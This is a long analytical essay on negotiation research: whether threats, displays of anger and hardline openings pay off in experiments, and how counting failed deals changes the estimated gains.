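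The same woman may therefore punish or accept, depending on what she expected, and a threat can change her expectations. If she thinks her message has persuaded him to share, she will be more frustrated when he grabs, and more willing to pay $3 to hurt him. If he understands this, he has reason to believe her. Unlike Schelling's enforceable bet, this commitment depends on both of them expecting the threat to work.

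### What the messages earned

Participants played 20 rounds, changing partners between rounds, and the experimenters paid them for one round chosen at random. In half of the sessions, the second player could send the first player a message of up to 140 characters. Across all the games, first players shared 40.8% of the time without messages and 58.2% of the time with them. Dufwenberg and colleagues sorted the messages by hand and found that 54% contained a threat.

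In the $13, $3 or nothing game, sharing rose from 35.4% to 63.3%. Second players punished 37.6% of grabs without messages and 30.9% with them. Without messages, then, a second player averaged

0.354 × 13 + 0.646 × 0.624 × 3 = about $5.81

The first term is the money from sharing, and the second is from grabs that she accepted. With messages, the same sum is $8.99, a gain of $3.18 per round, or 55%. Punishing also cost her less, about 34 cents a round instead of 73, because fewer first players grabbed. Part of her gain came from first players, whose average fell from $9.33 to $8.74. The rest was money that punishment would otherwise have destroyed.

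The draft gives the same rates for four other sets of payoffs, so the averages follow from the same arithmetic.

| Second player's payoff if he shares, or if he grabs and she accepts | First players who shared, without and with messages | Second player's average, without and with messages |
|---|---|---|
| $11 or $1 | 68%, 85% | $7.60, $9.46 |
| $12 or $2 | 65%, 75% | $8.19, $9.21 |
| $13 or $3 | 35%, 63% | $5.81, $8.99 |
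| $14 or $4 | 14%, 35% | $4.58, $6.92 |
| $15 or $5 | 8%, 25% | $5.45, $6.80 |

Second players earned more with messages in every game, by about $1 to more than $3. The gain was largest in the middle game. In the first two rows most people shared even without messages, and in the last two most grabbed despite them.

Sharing falls sharply as the second player's claim grows from $11 to $15 of the $20, but the cost of punishing also rises, from $1 to $5. People may yield to fair demands and resist greedy ones, or first players may have doubted that anyone would give up $5 to hurt them. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

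The gain also depended on first players overestimating the chance of punishment. At the start of each of these games, and again after any message, the experimenters asked both players how likely various moves were. Without messages, first players put the chance of being punished at 41% on average, and second players put the chance that they would punish at 38%. With messages, the figures were 60% and 45%. First players were therefore about right without messages but overestimated the danger with them. They did so over 20 rounds in which they could see what their partners did, so the mistake is fairly durable, but the games don't show whether it would survive years of dealing with threats.

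### How much of the gain came from threats

The draft compares threats with other messages in the sessions that allowed messages. In the simple version of the game, first players shared 65.8% of the time after a threat and 46.4% after any other message. This comparison is not randomised, because the second players chose what to write. Those who sent more threats said afterwards that they were more willing to punish unfair offers and less inclined to think that people mean well, and they may also write differently in other ways. Threats also became more common during the early rounds, while sharing increased over the session, so part of the difference could come from practice.

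Dufwenberg and colleagues partly correct for this with a regression that controls for the payoffs, the round and differences between individual players. They estimate that the odds of sharing are about 1.5 times as high after a threat as after another message, compared with 2.2 times in the raw figures for the simple game. The regression also covers a longer version of the game, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that the raw gap overstates the effect of the threats.

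The comparison between sessions is safer, since the experimenters decided which sessions could send messages. In the simple game, 38% of first players shared in the sessions without messages and 57% in the sessions with them. But this 19-point gain is the effect of being able to send any message, including appeals to fairness and friendly remarks. First players who received a message without a threat shared 46% of the time, still more than the 38% in the sessions without messages. So either messages without threats helped as well, or second players tended to leave out the threat when the first player was already likely to share.

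### Stopping a grab and winning a concession

The first player in this game has not yet taken anything, so the second player's threat, if it works, deters him from taking. Most threats over a price have to compel the other side to concede, which Schelling thought was harder, so an estimate from the simple game may overstate the gain from threats in haggling.

The longer version comes closer to compelling, because a threat there is a demand that the first player back off from something he has started. He has to grab twice before the second player can respond, and she can write to him only after his first grab. Of the first players who had grabbed once, 20% backed off in the silent sessions and 46% in the sessions with messages. The two groups were probably alike, since similar shares of first players had made the first grab in both kinds of session (71% and 74%). The gain is larger than in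 the simple game.

This is better evidence that threats work in a negotiation, but the setting still favours them, because backing off takes one click and everybody can see that the threat has worked. When people bargain over a price, a seller who lowers hers by $10 after a threat has no guarantee that the buyer won't ask for another $10.

### Bluffing, and what it costs

In the simple game, 137 first players grabbed after receiving a threat. The second players punished 59 of them, or 43%, compared with 18% when the message had contained no threat. Dufwenberg and colleagues read this as evidence that people tend to follow through on threats, but 57% of the second players whose threats were ignored took the small payoff and did not punish.

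Earlier experiments also point both ways. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), an earlier draft of the same study, summarises several of them. In ultimatum games run by Croson and colleagues (2003), people who threatened to reject low offers received higher ones, and did reject low offers more often. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) studied a game in which one person invests first and then bargains with a partner who can take advantage of the investment. They observed only nine threats. Five of the people who made them had occasion to carry them out, and one did. These numbers are too small to show much more than that people do bluff.

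Repetition also has mixed effects. Masclet and colleagues (2013) allowed threats in a game where people contribute money to a common fund. Contributions rose, but the effect shrank as the game went on. García and colleagues (2015) used a game in which each side can stand firm or give way, and found that players learned over repeated rounds that threats could benefit them. The threats' success depended on their credibility.

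A second player in the Dufwenberg experiment could bluff without hurting her reputation because her next partner did not know what she had done. Her threats may have been believable partly because other people in the room had punished somebody at their own expense. If so, the $3.18 gain is the average for people in a room where some threats are real, and a lone negotiator who always bluffs could not count on it once her counterparts knew she was bluffing.

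### What the other side can do instead

The bicycle sale shows the difference between two kinds of threat that experimenters often treat as one. Suppose the buyer offers $410 and says "take it or leave it". If the seller refuses, she loses only his offer, so her minimum price is still whatever the shop will pay. She may accept if the shop offers $400, but the ultimatum is useless if it offers $445.

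A threatened review does lower her minimum price, as in the earlier example, because the damage follows her to the shop. If she is unsure whether he will post it, the minimum becomes

A − q × h

where A is the shop's offer, h is the harm and q is how likely she thinks it is that he will carry out the threat. With a $30 review and a q of 60%, the average belief about punishment in Dufwenberg's simple game with messages, her minimum falls by $18, from $400 to $382, or from $445 to $427. A good alternative therefore protects her fully from a threat to leave and only partly from a threat to harm her. In the second case she would still refuse $410.

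The long road in the trucking game protected players from threats, since a gate could not stop a truck that never used the main road. In the Dufwenberg game, the first player could only comply with a threat or risk losing everything. The Dufwenberg game therefore favours threats and is a poor guide to a market where the target can deal with someone else.

The formula assumes that the seller cares only about money. If she thinks the buyer has no right to threaten her, she may refuse $410 even if accepting would cost her less than the review. The formula also assumes that she cannot retaliate. If she could answer a bad review with a complaint that would cost the buyer $40, he would have good reason not to post the review, and she would have good reason to doubt his threat. The experiments only partly support the implication that equal power makes threats rare and harmless. Hornstein's players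 threatened less as their power became more equal, but in the trucking game, the women who both had gates used them anyway and lost more than anyone else.

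## Estimating the gain from showing anger

When a negotiator shows anger instead of making an explicit threat, the other side has to guess what will follow a refusal. A seller may lower her price because she concludes that a furious buyer can't pay much more, or she may resent his tone and refuse to lower it. In experiments, many people concede to an angry counterpart but also dislike him, so the gain depends on whether that dislike affects their offers.

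### The phone sale

Many later experiments take their task from *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), by the psychologists Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead. The details here come from van Kleef's doctoral thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004). The researchers put 128 students in separate cubicles and told them they would negotiate by computer with another participant. Each student was selling a consignment of mobile phones and had to settle the price, the warranty period and the length of the service contract. A price of $150 earned the seller 400 points and a price of $110 earned nothing. The best possible deal on all three issues was worth 760 points. Points became tickets in a lottery for about $40, which only sellers who reached a deal could enter.

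The buyer was a program that made every seller the same six offers, the first worth 110 points to the seller and the last worth 285. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the seller read a note about what the buyer meant to offer next. For about a third of the sellers, the note also expressed anger, as in "This offer makes me really angry". For another third it expressed happiness, and the rest saw only the intended offer. The researchers told sellers that the buyer did not know they could read these notes, so that the anger would look genuine.

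Between the first and sixth rounds, sellers lowered their demands by 210 points for the angry buyer, 173 for the neutral one and 122 for the happy one. Sellers thus conceded 37 points more to an angry buyer than to a neutral one, or about 5% of the maximum score. They conceded 51 points less to a happy buyer than to a neutral one, so a buyer pleased with an offer would have gained more by hiding their pleasure than a neutral buyer gained by seeming angry. Some studies compare anger only with happiness, which here would give a difference of 88 points, more than twice the gain from anger over a neutral tone.

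None of these figures is an agreed price, because the researchers stopped the talks after six rounds and left out the ten people who had reached a deal before then. When the talks stopped, the average seller was still asking for 462 points and the buyer was offering 285. The experiment shows how much sellers lower their demands when the buyer is angry, but not how many would have eventually settled rather than given up.

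### From anger to a limit

Sellers conceded more to an angry buyer than to a neutral one, which fits Van Kleef's prediction that people treat anger as information. A seller doesn't know how much the buyer can pay. His anger suggests that he has little room left, so she lowers her demand to avoid losing the sale. Psychologists call this way of estimating the other side's limit *tracking*. Van Kleef had also considered the opposite prediction, that anger is catching and sellers who face an angry buyer would get angry themselves and concede less. The sellers did get angrier, rating their own anger at 3.16 out of 5, compared with 2.48 for those with a neutral buyer, and they formed a much worse impression of him, but they still conceded more.

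If sellers use a buyer's mood to judge his limit, his mood should matter less when they can judge the limit another way. In a second experiment with 103 students, the program conceded one, two or three steps a round, and its notes were either angry or happy. The sellers also estimated the worst terms the buyer would accept, on a scale from 1 to 15, with higher numbers meaning a tougher limit.

| Buyer's concessions | Points conceded to an angry or a happy buyer | Estimated limit of an angry or a happy buyer |
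|---|---|---|
| Small | 240, 73 | 8.98, 7.17 |
| Moderate | 219, 146 | 8.38, 8.06 |
| Large | 208, 166 | 7.50, 7.38 |

The buyer's mood had a strong effect when he conceded little. When he conceded a lot, the difference between the angry and happy buyers could be due to chance, presumably because a buyer who keeps raising his offer shows he has room to do so. Anger should therefore add more to a hardline strategy than to a softline one, although most of the change in the table comes from the happy buyer. He won 73 points with small concessions and 166 with large ones, while the angry buyer won between 208 and 240 with either. The experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show how much of the difference is a gain from anger and how much is a loss from happiness.

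When the buyer conceded little, controlling for the sellers' estimates of his limit reduced the statistical effect of his mood by about 40%, so tracking explains only part of the effect. As in the plant experiment, the sellers gave these estimates after bargaining, so the estimates may partly result from their concessions.

Those sellers thought they were reading private notes, but a negotiator who uses anger as a tactic directs it at the other side. In a third experiment, 77 students saw both the private notes and messages the buyer had supposedly chosen to send them. Angry messages frightened the sellers, and the private notes then influenced them less. Van Kleef had predicted this, reasoning that fear draws attention to the danger and leaves less for working out what the buyer really wants. Someone who receives an angry message may therefore concede out of fear, without estimating the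 other side's limit.

The basic finding has held up in an independent direct replication, which repeated the original study with new participants. Pollmann, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2017), in *Boosheid en blijdschap in onderhandelingen* ("Anger and happiness in negotiations"), found almost the same pattern and judged the effect robust and of medium size, according to FORRT's *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The original result is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke, but the replication used the same program and small stakes.

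### Conceding and resenting

Van Kleef and De Dreu (2010), in *Longer-term consequences of anger expression in negotiation*, describe two ways anger can change what the other side does. The recipient may moderate her demands because she infers that the angry person has tough limits, or she may feel that he has treated her unfairly, get angry herself and want to get even. The same message can therefore draw a concession from one person and a refusal from another.

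To see which route would prevail, the researchers had 74 students negotiate twice. Participants whose buyer had been angry in the first round thought worse of him, but in the second they demanded less than participants whose buyer had been neutral. If they believed they were now dealing with somebody else, the earlier anger made no difference. The resentment didn't make them bargain harder, and it had little opportunity to affect anything else, because the researchers had assigned the partners and nobody could choose to avoid the angry buyer.

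Researchers also use "tough" in two senses. Hunsaker (2018), in *Reciprocal Anger, Threat, or Tracking*, points out that some ask participants what the angry person's lowest acceptable deal was, while others ask how threatening and dominant he seemed. When Hunsaker measured both, it was the feeling of threat that explained the concessions. This fits Sinaceur and colleagues' finding that people read a threat into angry messages. Anger may therefore work only on people who have something to fear from the negotiator.

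### The pooled estimates

Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Emotional Expressions in Negotiation*, pooled 64 published and unpublished studies from three decades. Negotiators who expressed negative emotions generally won more concessions, but the other side trusted them less and felt worse about the negotiation. Sharma and colleagues write that the concessions "presumably" bring the negotiator a more valuable deal. They are right to hedge, because a participant can concede a lot, as the phone sellers did, without ever reaching an agreement.

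*The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of behavior, using 185 effects from 67 papers with 15,462 participants. The table gives its estimates for anger compared with a neutral expression. The correction for publication bias adds the studies that seem to be missing from the pool, including three for concessions.

| Reaction to anger | Number of effects | g before correction | g after correction |
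|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 23 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Prosocial behavior | 15 | −0.34 | −0.55 |
| Perceived unfairness | 10 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Wish for revenge | 5 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

If bicycle prices have the $16 standard deviation assumed earlier, a g of 0.26 would raise the seller's price by about $4. With that gain, anger would pay if she closed at least 83% of her negotiations, compared with her usual 90%. The corrected estimate has an interval from 0.10 to 0.42, which puts the break-even rate between 87% and 79%. At the low end of the interval, losing three sales per hundred negotiations would cancel the gain.

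Anger reduces prosocial behavior, which means acts that benefit someone else, such as helping or cooperating. The −0.55 and the 0.26 can't be compared directly because they come from different sets of effects, but they suggest that people may give an angry person what they think he can extract from them while withholding anything optional. This costs little to a buyer who only needs the bicycle handed over, but one who hopes for a free spare tyre or a Sunday pickup may lose more than $4.

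The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is also less certain than the interval around −0.55 suggests. That interval (−0.65 to −0.46) is less than a third as wide as the one before the correction (−0.65 to −0.02), although the underlying studies disagree a great deal.

### Who concedes to anger

Across the studies Wang and colleagues pooled, about two-thirds of the variation in anger's effect on concessions reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. So although the average gain is 0.26, anger wins much larger concessions in some settings and none in others.

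#### Power and alternatives

Power makes the largest difference to whether anger works. Recipients with little power conceded much more to an angry counterpart than to a neutral one (g = 0.88), while recipients with a lot of power conceded about the same to both (−0.03). Anger won concessions when the angry person was powerful (0.79) but reduced them when that person was weak (−0.65). Wang and colleagues based these four estimates on only ten effects, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

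Other experiments found effects in the same direction. Van Kleef, van Dijk and colleagues (2008), in *Anger in social conflict*, review a face-to-face experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which showing anger won more than showing happiness only when the other side had few alternatives. They also describe five studies of students, managers and the general public in the Netherlands and Italy. The other side's anger strongly affected negotiators with poor alternatives, little support from their managers or a low position in the organisation, but not those with good alternatives, strong backing or high rank.

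So a good alternative protects people from anger much as it protects them from a threat to leave. A negotiator deciding whether to show anger often doesn't know what the other side's alternative is.

Recipients also need time to think about what the anger means. In another study that Van Kleef and colleagues review, participants under little time pressure conceded to an angry opponent, while those under high pressure thought less about his messages and ignored his mood. This goes against the common idea that anger works by rushing people into a decision.

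#### Culture

Wang and colleagues found that anger won concessions in Western studies (g = 0.33, from 22 effects) but not in Eastern ones (−0.13, from four). The Eastern interval runs from −0.55 to 0.30, so anger may have hurt or helped there. Dislike does not explain the gap, because Eastern participants viewed angry people less negatively than Western participants did. Four effects are too few to show why the results differed, and negotiators outside Western countries can't count on a gain.

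#### What the anger is about

Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) compared anger at an offer with anger at the negotiator who made it. They reasoned that a seller should concede when a buyer is angry at her offer, because she can infer something about his limit from that anger. If he is angry at her as a person, she learns nothing about his limit and has a reason to feel insulted. Van Kleef and De Dreu cite the study as evidence that anger can make people want to retaliate and bargain more competitively. A buyer is therefore safer saying "that price makes me furious" than "you are a greedy woman", though even the milder version may offend her.

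The effect of anger also depends on what the dispute is about. In Harinck and Van Kleef's experiments, which Wang and colleagues include in their pool, people in conflicts over values rated an angry counterpart about one standard deviation more unfair than a neutral one. In conflicts over interests, such as money, the two ratings were almost the same. A counterpart's anger also increased the wish for revenge in conflicts over values but not over interests, though each group had only 17 people. Anger is therefore safer when haggling over a price, which is a matter of interests, than in a dispute over values, such as whether a firm should close on a religious holiday.

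#### Intensity

Most experimenters treat anger as either present or absent, but Hunsaker describes a study by Adam and Brett (2018) that varied its strength. Mild and moderate anger won concessions, while participants saw intense anger as inappropriate and conceded less to it. Hunsaker's own first study also found that mild and moderate anger won more than no anger or intense anger.

His second study, with pairs of live negotiators who could trade across several issues, did not support his predictions about how the strength of anger would affect the value of their deals. He suggests that the sample size and design may explain this. A negotiator also can't control exactly how strong her anger seems to her counterpart. A message she considers firm may strike him as abusive, and she will then win fewer concessions.

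#### Faked anger

Anger also has to be convincing. Jang and Bottom cite experiments by Tng and Au (2014) in which anger won concessions only if the recipient believed it was sincere. In Van Kleef's experiments, participants read angry notes that the other side supposedly didn't expect them to see, so they had little reason to suspect the anger was faked. Real negotiators can rarely convey anger this way.

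Anger reduces trust in any case. In an experiment by Côté and colleagues that Wang and colleagues include, 130 participants trusted an angry counterpart about one standard deviation less than a neutral one. Campagna and colleagues study faked anger. In four of their experiments, participants rated the angry person 0.8 to 1.7 standard deviations less honest than a neutral one. They may have sensed that the anger was fake, or they may think badly of anyone who is rude to them. Either way, anger hurts a negotiator who needs the other side to believe what she says about the bicycle's condition.

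### Anger between two people

A scripted buyer feels no anger, but a person who acts angry may come to feel it, and angry people tend to bargain badly. In an experiment that Van Kleef and colleagues review, Allred and colleagues (1997) found that negotiators who felt angry and had little compassion for each other achieved smaller joint gains. Pillutla and Murnighan (1996) found that anger was a better predictor of whether people would reject a low offer than the unfairness of the offer was. A seller who works herself into a rage to win $4 might turn down a price she would gladly have accepted when calm.

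In the software sale described earlier, Jang and Bottom tested tactical anger on people who could react. The pairs had ten minutes to settle five issues by instant message, with up to $11.50 at stake and $1 for anyone who failed to agree. The researchers told some buyers that their company had found anger effective and others that it preferred a neutral tone.

Jang and Bottom estimate that the buyers who were supposed to act angry earned 37 points (about 4 cents) less than the neutral buyers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It made no difference how angry the buyer seemed to the seller, or to independent coders who read the messages. Jang and Bottom note that Campagna and colleagues also found no benefit from anger when two people bargained for real money.

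This result deserves some weight, but less than the contrast with the phone sale suggests. In the experiment, 37 buyers were told to act angry and 28 to stay neutral. With groups of that size, the margin of error is about half a standard deviation either way, so the data are compatible with both no gain and the pooled estimate of 0.26. The buyers who failed to seem angry would also have diluted any effect. The result is harder to reconcile with a gain as large as the 0.88 for recipients with little power, because these sellers had only $1 to fall back on and should have been easy to frighten.

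Jang and Bottom attribute the difference from earlier experiments mainly to those experiments' low stakes, since people have more reason to put up with unpleasant messages when points are worth cash. In a supporting experiment, 125 students chose between hypothetical negotiations and valued extra points much more when the points would turn into money.

The buyer could still lose money after the deal, because the seller privately chose how much to spend on the project, and more spending raised its chance of success from 50% to as much as 80%. Sellers who thought the buyer was angrier also thought he cared less about their interests, and they spent less. The link was modest. Each extra point of perceived anger, on a nine-point scale, went with about 56 points less spending, which lowers the chance of success by roughly half a percentage point. Success was worth $20 more to the buyer than failure,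 so his expected loss was about 10 cents per point of perceived anger. Buyers told to act angry scored 2.4 points higher on perceived anger, which makes their expected loss about 23 cents, before accounting for any bonus they owed the seller for success.

However, the instruction to act angry did not itself reliably reduce spending. Spending was reliably lower only when sellers perceived more anger, which the researchers could not assign at random. A seller who disliked the buyer for some other reason might both rate him as angrier and spend less on his project. Resentment at the buyer's anger could plausibly explain the link, but this experiment does not prove that anger caused the lower spending.

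#### The cost to the person who shows it

A payoff measured in dollars leaves out how the tactic feels. In the experiment with hypothetical negotiations, students would have given up about 11,500 points to avoid receiving an angry message and about 26,800 to avoid sending one, although the whole issue under negotiation was worth at most 15,000. People often overstate what they would pay, and these students had no money at risk. But many buyers in the live experiment passed up the bonus for seeming angry, which is consistent with the students' answers.

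Jang and Bottom also asked 300 people who negotiate at work to imagine bargaining over an issue worth $120. On average, they expected angry messages to win a concession of about $30 and polite ones about $52, and they would have wanted about $60 to feel all right about sending the angry ones. Experienced negotiators may be right, or they may underrate a tactic they find distasteful and seldom try. Their forecasts contradict the scripted experiments, in which anger won more, and the live experiment was too small to settle the question.

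For a human negotiator, this discomfort is another drawback of the tactic. It would not appear in the accounts of a firm that employs the negotiator, and a program does not feel it at all.

Jang and Bottom asked 110 adults to recall a past negotiation, and those who had faked more anger had also felt more of it. Faking anger had no reliable link with how well the negotiation had gone, but people who had felt angrier reported worse results and less satisfaction. These are memories, so a bad outcome may have caused the anger or coloured how people remembered it. Negotiators who can fake anger without feeling it may avoid that loss, but we can't tell from the scripted experiments how many people manage this.

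## Counting the deals that fail

An angry buyer who might have got $4 off a bicycle gets nothing if the seller stops replying. Most estimates of the gains from pressure are averages over people who kept bargaining or reached a deal. To judge whether a tactic is worth using, we also need to know how many people it drives away.

### Scoring only the completed deals

Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, reviewed 1,015 studies and found that 58% did not mention impasses in their results. In another 98, the researchers excluded impasses from the analysis. Only 61 gave a failed negotiation some other value, and just 19 of those used what the negotiator would get from her alternative, which is the value the payoff test needs.

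Giving failed deals the wrong value can be as misleading as leaving them out. In an older sample of 34 studies that the review describes, 15 scored an impasse as if the two sides had met in the middle. The ultimatum that cut the bicycle seller's rate of agreement from 90% to 70% left her $4.40 worse off per negotiation. If a failed sale counts as a $50 gain, as it would under midpoint scoring, the ultimatum seems to average $55.60 and ordinary bargaining $50. An impasse should score zero if the scale measures her gain over the shop's offer. If the scale measures the price, a zero treats a lost $450 sale as a loss of $450, when she loses only $50 by selling to the shop instead. Almost any tactic that risks a deal will then look ruinous.

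Experimenters also design tasks in which few negotiations can fail. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched the text of more than 175 negotiation exercises and found 3,055 words that suggested a deal, such as "agree", and 232 that suggested an impasse. They discuss a study by Gelfand and colleagues (2013) in which 29% of negotiations ended without a deal. In a second, almost identical study, the researchers first told participants that their goal was to negotiate an agreement worth as many points as possible, and only one negotiation in 87 failed.

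The pooled estimate for hardline strategies has a similar problem. In 64% of the effects it combines, participants earned a reward only if they reached a deal, so they had reason to put up with a lot before walking away.

Negotiations fail far more often outside the laboratory. More than half of the haggling on eBay ends without a deal. In a survey by Schweinsberg and colleagues, respondents said that 29% of their most recent negotiations had ended that way. Both sides had wanted to stop in only 17% of those failures, one side had in 39%, and neither had in 44%.

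### From an effect size to a share of deals

Petrowsky and colleagues treated an impasse as a yes-or-no outcome, and estimated that ambitious openings lead to fewer deals (g = −0.42). To use this in the payoff test, we have to turn it into a share of deals. The usual method imagines that each pair has a hidden willingness to settle, and that they make a deal when it passes some threshold. If willingness follows a logistic curve, which looks much like a bell curve, then

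ln R = 0.42 × π/√3

and R is about 2.14. R is an odds ratio, and the odds here are the number of deals for every failure. The bicycle seller normally makes nine deals for every failure. Dividing nine by 2.14 leaves 4.2 deals per failure, so she now closes 81% of her negotiations instead of 90%.

If the high opening also raises her gain on each completed sale from $50 to $58, she averages $46.85 per negotiation, compared with $45 before. Averaging only the completed sales would show an $8 improvement, but the improvement across all negotiations is less than $2. The $8 rise is half a standard deviation, close to RoBMA's corrected estimate. With the uncorrected estimate she would average about $55 per negotiation, and with the lowest corrected estimate about $44, which is less than the $45 she averages without the tactic.

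The size of the harm is uncertain too. The interval around −0.42 runs from −0.73 to −0.11, so she could close between 71% and 88% of her negotiations and average between about $41 and $51. If we leave out the five comparisons of nearly identical openings, the remaining effects average about −0.60, and she would close 75% of her negotiations and average less than $44.

The result also depends on how often she made a deal to begin with. If p is her normal share of deals, her share with the high opening is

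p / (p + R × (1 − p))

The table applies this to several starting points, with the same gains of $50 and $58.

| Deals without the high opening | Deals with it | Average gain without it, and with it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | $49.50, $56.77 |
| 90% | 81% | $45.00, $46.85 |
| 71% | 53% | $35.50, $30.93 |
| 50% | 32% | $25.00, $18.46 |

The high opening does very well in the first row, which resembles a laboratory task where almost everyone agrees. It loses money in the third row, which uses the survey's failure rate. The fourth row matches an experiment by Parlamis and Ames (2010) in which half of the email negotiations ended in an impasse, compared with 30% of those held face to face. On these figures, the high opening pays only for a seller who normally closes at least 86% of her negotiations.

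This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that a high opening divides the odds of a deal by the same amount everywhere, and the 13 effects behind the estimate are too few to test that. The conversion is exact only if the original calculation used the same formula to turn counts of deals into g. Petrowsky and colleagues translate −0.42 as 60 out of 100 negotiators suffering from a higher risk of impasse. That figure shows the size of the effect, starting from an even split, and does not mean that 60 in 100 negotiators who open ambitiously lose their deal.

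### Refusing money on principle

Economists use the ultimatum game to study why a buyer might refuse a price that is better than his alternative. One player, the *proposer*, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the other, the *responder*, refuses. A responder who cares only about money will accept a single cent, since it is better than nothing, and a proposer who expects this will offer the cent and keep the rest. Real responders often refuse small shares, as Güth and colleagues reported in 1982.

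The proposer therefore has to weigh a larger share against a greater chance of getting nothing. The threat experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues includes a small ultimatum game that lets us work out this trade-off. A first player who grabs in effect offers the second player a few dollars of the $20, and she can accept or leave both of them with nothing. The draft gives the share of second players who accepted $3 when nobody could send messages. For $4 and $5, we can calculate that share from second players' average earnings.

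| Amount left to the second player | Share who accepted | First player's average after grabbing |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 62% | $10.60 |
| $4 | about 76% | about $12.20 |
| $5 | about 92% | about $13.90 |

At first, each extra dollar he left her raised his average earnings, because the increase in acceptances more than made up for the dollar he gave up. But if he left her $7, he would keep only $13 even if everybody accepted, which is less than he averaged by leaving her $5. The most profitable offer in whole dollars is therefore $5 or $6, a quarter of the money or a little more. The lowest offer in the table earned him over $3 less than the best one.

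Second players might react differently to a proposer who could choose any division. The first players here had only one alternative to offering $5, and it gave the second player $15, which was most of the money. She may have thought it reasonable for him not to give her that much, and so accepted $5 more readily than she would have from someone who could have offered half.

#### Refusals when costs are private

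People also refuse profitable offers when they can't see how much the proposer is keeping. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, paired 360 participants in a game where each player knew only their own costs and could pay into a project that benefited the other. The proposer made a single offer, under which both would contribute and one might also pay the other a fee. If the responder refused, nobody contributed. Responders refused 25 (19%) of the 129 offers that would have left them better off.

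In another version, the players could still choose to contribute after a refusal. A player who cared only about money would not have contributed at that point, but responders now refused 41 of 122 profitable offers, or 34%. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest these responders hoped the proposer would contribute anyway and let them benefit for free. An ultimatum may therefore fail more often if the recipient thinks the negotiation isn't over.

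In a third version, the pairs could also chat for three minutes before the offer. Responders refused only 11 of 147 profitable offers, or about 7%. Part of the reason is that proposers had become more generous, asking for less money or even offering some. But a negotiator who sends an ultimatum without conversation will probably get more refusals than one who has talked to the other side first.

#### Stakes and alternatives

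People should refuse unfair offers less often as the amount at stake grows, even if the proportions stay the same, because it is easier to give up $3 to punish a greedy stranger than to give up $3,000. Consistent with this, *Infuriating Impasses* (Yip and Schweinsberg, 2017) describes an experiment by Van Dijk and colleagues (2008) in which responders rejected offers from angry proposers when the consequences of rejection were not severe. Laboratory games played for a few dollars may therefore overstate how often people would refuse a good price for a house. They may be a better guide to small sales and subscriptions, where people lose little by walking away.

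The other side's alternative also matters. Schweinsberg and colleagues report that negotiators with attractive alternatives reach more impasses, even when a deal exists that both sides would prefer. If the shop offers the bicycle seller $440, she loses less when an ultimatum fails, but the ultimatum is more likely to fail if the buyer can get the same bicycle elsewhere for $460. She knows what the shop will pay but has to guess at the buyer's other options, so she can easily underestimate the risk of failure.

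### Walking out on an extreme demand

*Starting high and ending with nothing* (Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which extreme first offers offended people and led them to walk away. The offers helped the people who made them only when the talks ended in a deal. When Petrowsky and colleagues included impasses, a large gain became a loss in one experiment, where about half of the participants had reached no deal.

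The walk-outs also depended on power. In an experiment that Schweinsberg and colleagues summarise in their review, Wiltermuth, Raj and Wood (2018) varied how much power negotiators had and how dominantly they behaved. Those who acted dominantly without the power to back it up had more impasses, especially when the other side had an attractive alternative. This suggests that a hard line is riskiest for someone who needs the deal, because he is more likely to provoke a walk-out and has less to fall back on if it happens.

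A hard line might drive people away because it leaves them with less money, or because it breaks the common rule that a concession deserves one in return. The early experiments on hardline bargaining could not separate these explanations, because a negotiator who gives little also fails to reciprocate. Mertes and colleagues had participants negotiate with a confederate, an actor working for the researchers, who followed different patterns of concessions. Small concessions led to more impasses because participants stood to get less, not because the confederate failed to reciprocate.

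Anger and the belief that the confederate did not really want a deal also helped explain the impasses. That belief is especially risky for a hardline seller, because a buyer who thinks she is wasting his time has no reason to wait for her next concession. She might avoid some walk-outs by making clear that she wants to sell, but Mertes and colleagues did not test this, and the buyer would also learn that she is less likely to leave.

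Negotiators have other ways to ask for a lot with less risk. Ames and Mason (2015) found fewer impasses when people made an offer as a range, such as $5,000 to $7,000 for a car. Sinaceur and colleagues (2013) found that talks were less likely to end in an impasse when the first offer came later, because the two sides had exchanged more information by then.

### Walking out on an angry counterpart

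In most experiments that found a gain from anger, participants could not leave the negotiation. Yip and Schweinsberg ran three experiments in which people could walk out.

In the first experiment, 302 people recruited online played landlords negotiating over a studio apartment. Nearly all asked for $1,500 a month, and a program playing the renter offered $1,000. Half then read that their offer was too high, and the other half read "your offer really pisses me off", followed by a complaint that this was an annoying way to start. They could then make another offer, accept or leave. In the second experiment, 187 students played recruiters setting an intern's salary. In the third, 1,003 people haggled over a backpack, and the program sent its message in either the first or the fifth round.

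| Experiment | Left a neutral counterpart | Left an angry counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment, first round | 3% | 11% |
| Internship, first round | 2% | 14% |
| Backpack, first round | 31% | 61% |
| Backpack, fifth round | 23% | 38% |

Anger raised the share of walk-outs by between 8 and 30 percentage points. The pooled gain from anger, about $4 on the bicycle, would make up for at most seven lost deals in every hundred negotiations. At the top of that estimate's interval, it would make up for 11, and only the apartment result shows a smaller increase in walk-outs. If these walk-out rates applied to the seller's negotiations, anger would cost her money in almost every case.

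These walkaway rates are probably too high for most real sales. A landlord who left gave up 10 cents and a chance at 15 more. A backpack buyer who left gave up a chance at 25 cents, and 31% of the buyers left after reading only that their offer was too low, so they evidently had little reason to stay. Yip and Schweinsberg acknowledge that people may behave differently when more money is at stake. The angry message was also crude, and a buyer who calmly said that the price annoyed him might drive fewer people away.

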